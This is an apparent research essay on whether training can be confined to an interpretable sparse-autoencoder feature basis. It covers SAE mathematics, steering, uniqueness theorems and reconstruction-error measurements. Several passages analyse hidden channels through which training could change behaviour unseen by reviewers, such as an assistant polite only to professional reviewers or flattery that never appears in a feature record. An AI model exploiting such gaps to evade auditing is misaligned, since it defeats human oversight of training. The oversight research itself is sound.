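# Can Optimization Pressure Be Confined to an Interpretable Feature Basis?

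## Sparse autoencoders, steering and what confining training to features would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of features. Each feature is a number with a direction, and most have a label in words, such as "formal greetings" or "errors in code". Researchers built SAEs to describe what happens inside a model, but they can also use them to steer it, because turning a feature up or down often changes the model's behavior in a way that fits the label.

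That raises the possibility of training that people could inspect. Suppose a company wants its assistant to be more polite. Ordinary training would adjust the model's weights, often billions of them, until the replies improved. If training could act on the model only by turning labelled features up and down, the company would have a list of what had changed. It is much less clear whether the list would be complete and whether its labels would mean what they seem to mean.

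### Activations and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, that vector has 4,096 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which researchers usually study the activation called the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the token's starting vector plus the output of every component so far. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add another vector to it, and the later layers will process that vector along with the rest.

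Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Directions in the space of activations have proved more useful. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as politeness corresponds to a direction, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can exceed this limit by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so a readout along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping concepts that are present.

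A network can tolerate this when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. For example, positive values could stand for politeness and negative values for chess. If a text has only one of these features, you can tell which from the sign, but if it has both, they cancel and the information is lost. When each feature is rare, the two seldom occur together, so a decoder that zeroes values of the wrong sign for each feature recovers both almost perfectly. A purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

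Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features even without superposition. Finding interpretable features with an SAE therefore does not prove that they are the units the model computes with.

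### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, the encoder turns an activation x into a code f, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b. Each entry of f is the value of one feature, the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The code f is much longer than the activation. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides about 64,000 features at every layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) went up to 34 million features for one layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

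Training the SAE means minimizing a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

The left-hand term measures the approximation error. The other term sums the magnitudes of the feature values, which drives most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. The aim is to limit the number of active features (the average per token is called L0), but that count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The sum of magnitudes is used as a substitute. Shrinking every feature value and lengthening the decoder columns to match would lower this penalty without increasing sparsity, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one.

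Two variants are common. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values for each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs are TopK, with k set to 50 or 100, so at most 100 features are active per token.

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the difference between the activation and its approximation. This error can be large. The approximations by Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% outside the features.

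The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers label features after training, typically by collecting the passages on which a feature is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls this kind of interpretation correlational, since it describes the contexts in which a feature appears without examining its role in the computation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, similarly distinguish the encoder, which is a detector, from the decoder, which is a generator. A label is evidence about the detector, so it doesn't settle what turning the feature up will do. If a feature is active on the words "thank you", turning it up might make the assistant thank people, or it might equally make the assistant answer "you're welcome" to someone who never thanked it.

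### Steering, and what happens to the error

Steering changes behavior by adding feature directions to an activation:

x' = x + W_dec v

Here v has one entry per feature, nearly all of them zero, and the added vector W_dec v is the edit. If the entry for "formal greetings" is 3, the edit includes three times that feature's direction. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, suppressing a Chinese-language feature stopped an English reply from drifting into Chinese. Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They also report that steering can change a model's demeanor, which is the kind of control a politeness project would need.

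Many implementations take a longer route. They encode the activation, alter the code, decode it, and add the reconstruction error back at the end. The result is the same:

x' = [W_dec (f + v) + b_dec] + [x − W_dec f − b_dec]

x' = x + W_dec v

Everything except the edit cancels. Clamping, which fixes feature i at a set value c, is the special case v_i = c − f_i. Ferrao and colleagues apply a ReLU to f + v so that no feature goes below zero. A requested reduction of 5 in a feature at 2 therefore lowers it by only 2. The formula still holds if v is the actual change rather than the requested one.

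The alternative is to throw the error away and pass on only the decoded features:

x' = x̂ + W_dec v = x + W_dec v − e

Now the later layers receive only what the SAE's features represent. But even when v is zero, before any training, the model differs from the original. It has lost whatever the SAE failed to capture, some of which it needed, so it is less capable.

Keeping the error avoids that problem, since the model with v = 0 is exactly the original, but it also lets unexamined information through. An edit at one layer affects only later layers, so on a fixed text the error at the edited layer is the same after training as before, and training cannot hide anything new in it. Training can still exploit the unlabelled information already in the error, because later layers combine it with the edit, and the rule that decides when to make the edit may respond to it too.

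Barez and colleagues mention that fine-tuning the model around a fixed SAE, until the model's activations are sparse combinations of features, could reduce the SAE's reconstruction error while largely preserving performance. But this fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, and the original problem was that people find weight changes hard to read.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is hard to read

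A company might ordinarily make an assistant more polite by collecting pairs of replies, marking the more polite one in each pair, and adjusting the weights so that the model favors replies like it. The pairs don't specify which difference matters, and the more polite replies may also be longer, more apologetic, or quicker to agree with the user. Optimization pressure is the training objective's push toward any available change that lowers the loss, and making the model agree with everyone may lower it considerably.

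Suppose the assistant then turns out to be a flatterer. The cause is hard to find because, as Ferrao and colleagues explain, the new behavior and the old abilities sit in the same parameters, and the update changes parameters across the whole model. *DSPA* (2026), which proposes a steering method as a substitute, says this type of preference training can be effective but calls it expensive and opaque. Testing the replies is of limited help. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that a change in behavior may not be apparent from a model's outputs alone, and that a tester has to think of the prompt that would bring it out.

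Suppose instead that the record of a fine-tuning run listed changes by feature, with thanks up by 3, formal address up by 2, and agreement with the user up by 4. A reviewer could object to the increase in agreement before anyone used the flattering model, and an engineer could set that change to zero. Templeton and colleagues asked in 2024 whether features could reveal when fine-tuning makes undesirable behavior more likely. Confinement is more ambitious because it would allow training to change the model only through the features of a dictionary, so the record would include every change.

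### What full confinement requires

The aim is a legible record, meaning that someone who reads the labels and the sizes of the edits could correctly predict the change in behavior. This requires four conditions to hold.

1. The edit is written in features. Every change to an activation has the form W_dec v, with few enough nonzero entries for a person to get through.
2. The trigger rule takes only features as input. The trigger rule is the learned function that decides which features to edit on which token, and by how much.
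3. No other weights move, including those of the SAE.
4. The labels predict the effects of the edits, singly and in combination.

Confinement also requires the trigger rule to depend only on feature values, so that it has the form v = g(f). A rule of the form v = g(x) depends on the whole activation, and since x = x̂ + e, it can respond to the reconstruction error e. Suppose some pattern in the error happens to indicate that the user is a professional reviewer. Politeness training could then produce an assistant that is polite to reviewers and curt with everyone else. The record would correctly list "formal address" on the tokens where it was applied, but no label would explain why those tokens were chosen. The adapter that Ferrao and colleagues train takes the raw activation as input, so it does not meet this condition. *DSPA* maps prompt features to features that control the response, which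 is closer to what confinement needs, although it computes that map without training a steering policy.

Freezing the weights matters because labels assigned before training may no longer be accurate if the weights change. If the decoder columns drift during training, the feature labeled "thanks" may end up with a direction that has little to do with thanks. Changes to the later layers can also make the same edit produce a different reply.

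Engineers can enforce the restrictions on edits, inputs and weights by design, but they can't guarantee that a feature's label is accurate. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found that turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias also raised the model's scores for age bias, and concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active need not match its effect on outputs. Even if each feature does what its label suggests, modest increases in "warmth", "agreement" and "confidence" might together produce flattery, which would not appear in the record.

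If any of these conditions fails, there can be a hidden channel, meaning a way for training to change behavior without the change appearing in the feature record.

### Three experimental set-ups

Researchers have mostly worked with arrangements that meet some of the conditions and relax others.

Training only the adjustments to features comes closest to confinement. The experimenter freezes the model and its SAE and trains a small adapter that outputs the feature adjustments v for each token, as Ferrao and colleagues do. For the politeness project, this would produce a list of the features turned up and down. Because the adapter edits features and the original weights don't change, the remaining doubts are about the trigger rule and the labels.

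A looser arrangement trains the model's weights in the ordinary way but adds a penalty on chosen features. *Qwen-Scope* includes a worked case, aimed at models that slip into a language nobody asked for. Its loss is

L_training = L_cross-entropy + λ L_reduce

where the cross-entropy term is the usual objective of imitating the training replies, and L_reduce grows when the features of, say, Chinese rise above their usual level on text in other languages. The politeness version would train on courteous replies while penalizing a "flattery" feature. Here the weights are free to move, and the SAE supervises only the features on the list. That leaves room for rerouting, in which training reaches the same behavior by another path after one path has been blocked. A low reading on the flattery feature would be weak evidence that the flattery had gone, because training pushed directly on that reading.

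Other researchers fine-tune without restriction and then use features to describe how the model changed, a practice known as model diffing. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, learn one dictionary for both models and give priority to directions that change between them, because earlier dictionaries of this kind worked poorly when fine-tuning made only a narrow change. Model diffing can be applied to the training that companies already do. But it shows only the changes that the dictionary can express, and some of those may be due to chance in the particular run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) therefore repeats the training with different random seeds and counts a difference from the original model only if it exceeds the differences among the repeats. If two politeness runs that differ only in their seed differ from each other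 on "thanks" as much as either differs from the original model, the change in "thanks" is weak evidence of what politeness training does.

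## What the mathematics of dictionaries allows

Without a limit on v, requiring every edit to have the form W_dec v rules out no edits, even though it seems to tie training to a list of known directions.

Any 4,096 linearly independent directions span the whole space of Qwen3-8B's activations, and a dictionary of 64,000 directions normally contains many such sets. So for any vector u that training produces, some v satisfies W_dec v = u. A company could train a politeness edit without a dictionary and write it out in features afterwards. It could also choose from infinitely many such descriptions, because *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains that a full-rank system with more columns than rows has infinitely many solutions. Routing the edit through an adapter doesn't necessarily help either, since an adapter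 that computes v linearly from x through a narrow bottleneck is equivalent to a low-rank change to the weights.

### Limits on number, sign and size

Confinement therefore has to come from limits on v. The most useful is a limit on the number of nonzero entries. This is a severe restriction if the company fixes one list of 58 features for the whole run, because every edit then lies in the same 58-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. If the company instead allows any 58 features on each token, each edit can lie in any of a huge number of such subspaces, and over a long enough text the edits can together span the whole space.

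A limit on sign, such as allowing only increases, is a weak constraint when the dictionary is large. Training can still push against "formal greetings" by increasing a feature or a combination of features that points the other way, and a large dictionary usually has one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that found near-opposite pairs of directions in trained SAEs, which occur because ReLU and TopK allow only positive feature values. When an opposing direction is available, the limit mostly changes which feature names appear in the record.

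The size of an edit is simpler to limit. Because the dictionary directions have length one, an edit can't be longer than the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Capping that sum therefore limits how far training can push an activation, but not the direction of the push.

These limits also determine what happens when the dictionary lacks a feature. Suppose the model has a direction u for flattery, of length one, and the dictionary has no such feature. Let d be the closest direction it does have, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The best approximation to u that uses d alone is c d, and it leaves over

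‖u − c d‖² = 1 − c²

of the squared length. A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%, and a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%. Several features do better together. If "warmth", "agreement" and "confidence" are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.5 with flattery, the three of them leave only 25%.

The leftover may not matter. If the later layers respond only to the component along u, training can set "warmth" to 2 and get the full effect of u, plus a perpendicular component of length √3 that the loss does not penalize. A cap on size would make this harder.

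A direction unrelated to anything in the dictionary is much harder to reach with few features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and the best match among 64,000 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.07, which leaves more than 99% of the squared length unexplained. Limiting the number of features therefore does confine optimization, but it works best against directions unrelated to the dictionary, and the dictionary probably contains several features related to a missing one like flattery.

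### Different records of the same edit

The infinitely many descriptions cause a separate problem, which is easiest to see in two dimensions. Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another and label them A for courtesy, B for candor and C for brevity. They sum to zero:

A + B + C = 0, so A = −B − C

"Raise courtesy by 1" and "lower candor and brevity by 1 each" are therefore the same edit, so the later layers receive the same vector and produce the same reply. A reviewer reading a record of the edit would probably welcome one description and object to the other. Raising all three features by 5 has no effect, although the record would show three large changes.

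Both records describe the vector accurately, so we can't use algebra to tell which one describes the behavior. The vector's effect depends on what the later layers do with it, so we have to test the replies to find out whether the assistant becomes more courteous, or less candid and more long-winded.

The null space of W_dec is the set of all z with W_dec z = 0. Adding any nonzero z from this set to v changes the record but not the edit. In the example, the null space is the line of multiples of (1, 1, 1). For Qwen3-8B, it has about 60,000 dimensions.

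The same three directions also cause problems when an SAE encodes an activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which their true feature values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so these values produce the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the activation alone. The paper's SAE, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, recovers neither set of values. It takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, sets negative results to zero, and returns 0.3, 0 and 0. This leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length in the reconstruction error. The inputs to a trigger rule of the confined form v = g(f) would then be a small value for courtesy and zero for candor, although both features were present.

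### How much a sparse edit could encode

A limit on the number of features still leaves a great many choices. The number of ways to pick 58 features from a dictionary of 16,384 is about 2 to the power 550:

log₂ C(16384, 58) ≈ 550 bits per token

If each edit could also take one of 16 distinguishable sizes, that would add another 232 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 250,000 takes only about 18 bits, so the pattern of edits on a single token could in principle encode far more information than the token itself.

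This is a ceiling, and the information flow in a real system is probably far below it. Many selections give nearly the same edit, and different edits carry information only if later layers respond to them differently. The trigger rule can only pass on information in its input, and training has to find a use for that information. Still, a reviewer who sees only a list of average changes per feature can't tell which features changed on which tokens, and a rule such as "be polite to reviewers" would be visible in that pattern. Allowing only five features to change lowers the ceiling to about 63 bits, and allowing only one lowers it to about 14.

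### When a sparse description is unique

Sparsity can remove the ambiguity between records. The spark of a matrix, which David Donoho and Michael Elad introduced in 2003, is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If a vector v describes an edit and has fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries, then v is the unique sparsest description of that edit.

Bruckstein and colleagues give a short proof. If two different vectors v and v' produce the same edit, their difference lies in the null space, so it has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The difference can't have more nonzero entries than v and v' combined, so if v has fewer nonzero entries than half the spark, v' must have more than half.

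In the 120-degree example, the smallest linearly dependent set contains all three directions, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only edits to one feature. No other description of the edit "raise courtesy by 1" is as sparse. The guarantee fails for edits to two features. For example, "raise courtesy by 1 and candor by 0.5" is the same edit as "raise courtesy by 0.5 and lower brevity by 0.5".

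With random directions, descriptions can use many more features and still be unique. A random matrix with 4,096 rows has a spark of 4,097 with probability one, so any description with up to 2,048 features would be unique. Edits of 50 or 100 features would be well within that limit. But the directions of a trained dictionary aren't random, and computing their spark means searching through all subsets of columns.

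An easier bound to compute uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. As *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* (2021) recounts, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. If even one pair of features has a cosine of 0.5, this bound covers only edits to a single feature, and trained dictionaries contain pairs that are closer to parallel than that. No arrangement of 64,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence below about 0.015, so even with better training the bound could cover at most about 33 features, fewer than the 50 or 100 that the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs keep active.

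This is a worst-case bound, and typical cases are much better. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) shows that a generic sparse combination of random directions is unlikely to have another equally sparse description, even when the number of directions in the combination is nearly proportional to the dimension. "Generic" here means, roughly, that the coefficients were chosen without regard to the dictionary's geometry. The result would therefore apply to an edit with randomly drawn coefficients. Training does not draw them randomly, and if an ambiguous combination lowers the loss, optimization pressure favors it.

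### When the learned dictionary is the true one

All of this takes the dictionary as given. An SAE has to learn its directions from activations, and if it learns the wrong ones, a unique description in terms of them isn't very useful.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparse data can determine the true directions, apart from their order and scale. The proof assumes that each data point is a noiseless combination of at most k true directions, that different combinations of k directions always give different points (the spark condition again), and that the data include enough examples of every possible set of k features. Under these conditions, any method that reconstructs all the data with the right number of directions, using at most k at a time, must have found the true ones.

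The case k = 1 shows why. Every data point is then a multiple of one true direction. A rival dictionary that also uses one direction per point must have a direction along each of these lines, so it has the same directions. For larger k, the proof is harder and the amount of data required grows quickly. With random samples, k + 1 examples of each set of k features are enough. For pairs drawn from 16,384 features, that means about 400 million examples, which is feasible. For sets of 58, it means roughly 10¹⁶⁸. Far fewer examples might be enough, but no text corpus comes close to 10¹⁶⁸.

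Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) extends the result to noisy data and shows that some true directions are recoverable even when the spark condition fails or the learner overestimates how many there are. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown and identifies the smallest set that explains the data, but it still requires a limit on how many features each data point contains.

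Language models may violate most of these assumptions. Their activations are not exact sparse combinations of any known dictionary. Some features, such as a language and its alphabet, may always occur together, and then no amount of data can separate them. Some concepts may also not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether circular arrangements in activations are real two-dimensional features or the result of compressing correlated one-dimensional features into a layer. They also point out that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the assumptions fail, so a good reconstruction does not show that the assumptions hold.

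Whether a model's representation is linear may depend on how many dimensions it has. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyzes a network that learns to classify inputs whose correct labels depend on combinations of hidden variables. If the network has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations, the part of its best representation that affects the labels is linear. Sparse coding can then recover the individual variables, even when they outnumber the dimensions, provided that at most k are active and the spark exceeds 2k. With fewer dimensions than combinations, the best representation is generically nonlinear. In a test with eight relevant combinations, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones when they had two, four or six dimensions, and the two did equally well with eight or ten. Predicting the next token is also a classification problem, but we can't tell from the theorem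 whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for language.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the most optimistic recent theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that an exact sparse dictionary exists and that every combination of its features occurs in the data. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least twice as many features on some input. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that such a dictionary exists. It also doesn't rule out alternatives larger than the true dictionary, and nobody knows how large the true one would be.

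They do test the theory's prediction that, if true features exist, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found with a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. I think this is fairly good evidence that SAEs find something stable, at least in embedding models. It is less reassuring about confinement, because dictionaries find rare features last. A dictionary probably has a feature for politeness in general, but it might not have one for politeness reserved for professional reviewers.

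### Whether SAEs find it

Even if a unique true dictionary exists, an SAE may learn a different one. Two theoretical results on this appear to conflict. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is the unique solution to the SAE loss when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find that an SAE can reach near-zero loss on very sparse features without recovering any of them.

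The two results differ because they assume different SAEs. Cui and colleagues' result requires the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder, and the SAE to have exactly as many learned features as there are true ones. Tang and colleagues let the encoder and decoder differ, as they do in most SAEs for language models, and allow more learned features than true ones. The encoder can then measure each activation along the wrong directions while the decoder compensates to keep the output correct.

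They also show how training can get stuck. Suppose two true features, politeness and chess, are at right angles. One learned feature can become active for either of them and decode to half of each, while a second never becomes active. The loss is then clearly above its minimum, but its gradient is zero with respect to both the encoder and the decoder, so gradient descent stays there. A company that turned up the first learned feature to make an assistant politer would also get more chess. They propose feature anchoring, which ties some learned features to directions known in advance. This improved recovery in their tests, but it requires someone to know the directions that matter.

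Researchers can test recovery directly on synthetic data, where they know the true features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated samples with a few active features each, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a random matrix, and trained several kinds of SAE on the result. Their main score is the correlation between each learned feature and its best-matching true feature, where 1 is perfect.

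There was good reason to suspect the encoder, which is linear except for its threshold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that linear decoding can extract less than nonlinear decoding from the same activation. Ignoring constant factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that reading a million features, of which 100 are active, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical model has a few thousand.

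So they kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative method that solves for the sparse code of each sample separately. Scores barely changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4. FISTA with the true dictionary was nearly perfect, so the SAEs had mostly learned the wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the directions, scored about 0.75 to 0.95. With 100 true features, it reached about 0.98 after 1,000 samples, while ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with up to 100,000.

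At 100 features, however, the TopK SAE had learned good directions, with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones, but only about half of the features it activated were truly active, so the encoder looks like the weaker part there. At 5,000 features the classical method failed too, with cosines of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 for both approaches. I would not read too much into the 5,000-feature result, because the comparison used 5,000 samples with ten active features in each, so each feature appeared only about ten times, whereas SAEs for language models train on hundreds of millions of tokens.

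Nelson and colleagues used far more synthetic data, with 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions. They measured whether two training runs agree, which is a weaker test than recovering the true features but can also be applied to real models. Matched directions from two TopK runs had an average cosine of only 0.61, partly because the synthetic features could take negative values and TopK allows only positive ones. Allowing negative values raised the average to 0.94, and adding a multistep encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions raised it to 0.999. This is consistent with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that swapping the encoder achieves little, because they swapped it after training, when the directions were already wrong. Nelson and colleagues changed it during training, when it could still affect which directions the SAE learned.

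The improvement did not carry over to a real model. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK runs agreed with an average cosine of 0.81, and the full set of changes lowered this to 0.80, even though it gave the lowest reconstruction error. The codes agreed less than the directions did. On the same token, only about 40% of the features active in either of two TopK runs were active in both. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Two teams could therefore train SAEs on the same model with the same settings and produce different records of the same politeness edit.

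Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the true direction is high enough, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) finds features that pass this test and have no causal effect. One cause is that the test typically ignores sign, so it can accept a feature pointing opposite to the true direction, even though the encoder keeps only positive values.

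### Which description training would choose

The theorems establish which edits and descriptions are possible, but theory can predict only in simple cases which of them training would produce.

Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts v directly, for a single token, starting from zero. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, the gradient with respect to v is W_decᵀ g. For any z in the null space,

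z · (W_decᵀ g) = (W_dec z) · g = 0

so training never moves v along the null space. It ends at the description with the smallest sum of squares. For the edit A in the 120-degree example, this is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), or "raise courtesy by two thirds and lower candor and brevity by a third each". In a large dictionary the same effect would spread an edit over every feature that overlaps with it, and the record would be too long to read.

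A penalty on the sum of magnitudes gives (1, 0, 0) instead, because its sum is 1, against 4/3 for the spread-out version and 2 for "lower candor and brevity". The record is now "raise courtesy", which is short and sounds good. But the penalty selects it because it has the smallest sum, and would still select it if the replies were becoming evasive and long-winded.

Neither result applies exactly to a real adapter, which shares its weights across tokens and usually trains with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately. The mathematics also cannot determine whether politeness training would combine "warmth" and "agreement" into flattery, or use the choice of 58 features to single out reviewers. That depends on the reward, the training data, the later layers, and how much useful information the dictionary leaves in its reconstruction error. Researchers can measure the last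 of these.

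## Measurements of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct

The reconstruction error can be a hidden channel only if it is large enough to matter, it carries information that the model's later layers use, and training exploits that information. Researchers have measured the size of the error in many models, and they have some evidence about whether models use it. But they took these measurements on models that weren't being trained, so the results don't show whether training would exploit the error.

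### How much is missing

Researchers usually report the unexplained variance, which can be misleading. It is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation has entries, with at most 64 active per token. On Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs left only 0.04% of the variance unexplained, which sounds nearly perfect. But transformers produce enormous values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, as part of how they direct attention between tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these values put 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, then

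U_total ≈ (1 − w) U_rest

where U_rest is the unexplained share of everything outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, U_rest is 33%. Most of what a reader would want labelled, such as politeness or chess, presumably lies in the part that the SAE reconstructs badly.

| Model | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside the dominant direction | Loss of the original model | Increase with the reconstruction inserted |
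|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14% | 3.96 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9% | 23% | 3.19 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28% | 2.97 | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 22% | 2.88 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 26% | 2.73 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 2.51 | 0.115 |

The last two columns show the effect of discarding the error and passing on only the SAE's reconstruction. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, so an increase of 0.1 raises the model's perplexity by about 10%. For Pythia-6.9B, this substitution raises the loss to 3.20. On the same text, the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth of the size, has a slightly lower loss.

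These SAEs are small, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only 5 million tokens. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 100 million tokens to train an ordinary TopK SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each SAE raised the model's loss, by 0.07 at the best layer and 0.39 at the last.

Another common score, "loss recovered", makes the same results look much better. It compares the increase in loss from the reconstruction with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. At layer 11 of the Llama model, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.114 and the SAE scored 98%. Zeroing the activation raises the loss by about 6, which leaves the model close to useless, so almost any reconstruction would score well.

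Part of the damage is avoidable. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the error on the rest of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations fell from 33% to 22%, and the loss increase fell from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the error fell by less than 5%. With this fix, one number per token bypasses the dictionary, so a system that confines training to the dictionary would need a rule about whether training may change that number.

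Public SAEs differ in how far their headline scores can be trusted. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, large collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the total and corrected figures nearly agree. For the Qwen-Scope SAEs, they differ by a factor of about 100. That gap almost disappears if the evaluation excludes tokens with extreme activations, as Alibaba's team did in training.

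None of these percentages measures a share of behavior, because a direction's effect on the reply need not be proportional to the variance it carries. For example, a direction that carries a thousandth of the variance could determine whether the assistant is polite.

### Feature shrinkage

The SAE's own training objective causes some of the error. Suppose that only one feature is present, with a true value of g, and that the SAE has already learned its direction. If the SAE assigns it the value a, the training loss, with its penalty α on feature values, becomes

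(g − a)² + αa

and the minimum is at a = g − α/2. The SAE therefore reports every feature as weaker than it is. With α = 1, a feature at 3 becomes 2.5, and a feature at 0.4 disappears altogether. This is called feature shrinkage.

Shrinkage would make a steering record inaccurate in a predictable way. Clamping a feature to c adds c − a to the activation, where a is the feature's measured value. If the true value was a + α/2, the feature ends up at c + α/2, while the recorded value is c.

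TopK and JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid shrinkage because they limit the number of active features without penalizing their size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, still found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, were about 10% shorter than the activations. An SAE could produce this shortfall without shrinkage if it lacked some features but reported the rest accurately. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, their squared lengths add up to that of the activation, so a reconstruction 0.9 times as long as the activation leaves an error of 1 − 0.81, or 19% of the activation's squared length. If the reconstruction pointed in the right direction and was only too short, the error would be 1% of the squared length.

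Feature values can be wrong in other ways. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a different activation function gives a lower error than TopK when both have the same average number of active features. Part of the improvement comes from adjusting the values of features that are already active.

Dropping the penalty on size also makes features less consistent between training runs, because an SAE can then build the dominant direction from many different sets of features. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%. A moderate penalty may therefore be worth some shrinkage if people will read the features.

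### A floor under the error

Wider dictionaries leave less unexplained, and in 2024 it was natural to hope that the error would keep falling toward zero. That year Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the error of SAEs of many widths and found that the best description was a power law plus a constant:

U(n) = A n^(−b) + U(∞)

Here n is the number of features, and U(∞) is the error that would remain no matter how wide the dictionary became. They speculated that some of the activation has structure too dense for an SAE to express with a few features, such as Gaussian noise.

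Small experiments from 2026 show the same flattening. In one set of GPT-2 runs, Delisle and Tan halved and doubled the usual dictionary size. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 17.6% with about 1,500 features, 14.9% with about 3,100 and 13.1% with about 6,100. The first doubling removed 2.7 percentage points and the second removed 1.8. If each further doubling removed two thirds as much as the one before, the error would level off at about 9.5%. Three measurements are just enough to fit the formula's three unknowns, so this illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

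Allowing 128 active features instead of 64 reduced the error from 14.9% to 11.3%, a larger improvement than doubling the dictionary gave. But it would also double the length of each token's record.

### Predicting the error from the activation

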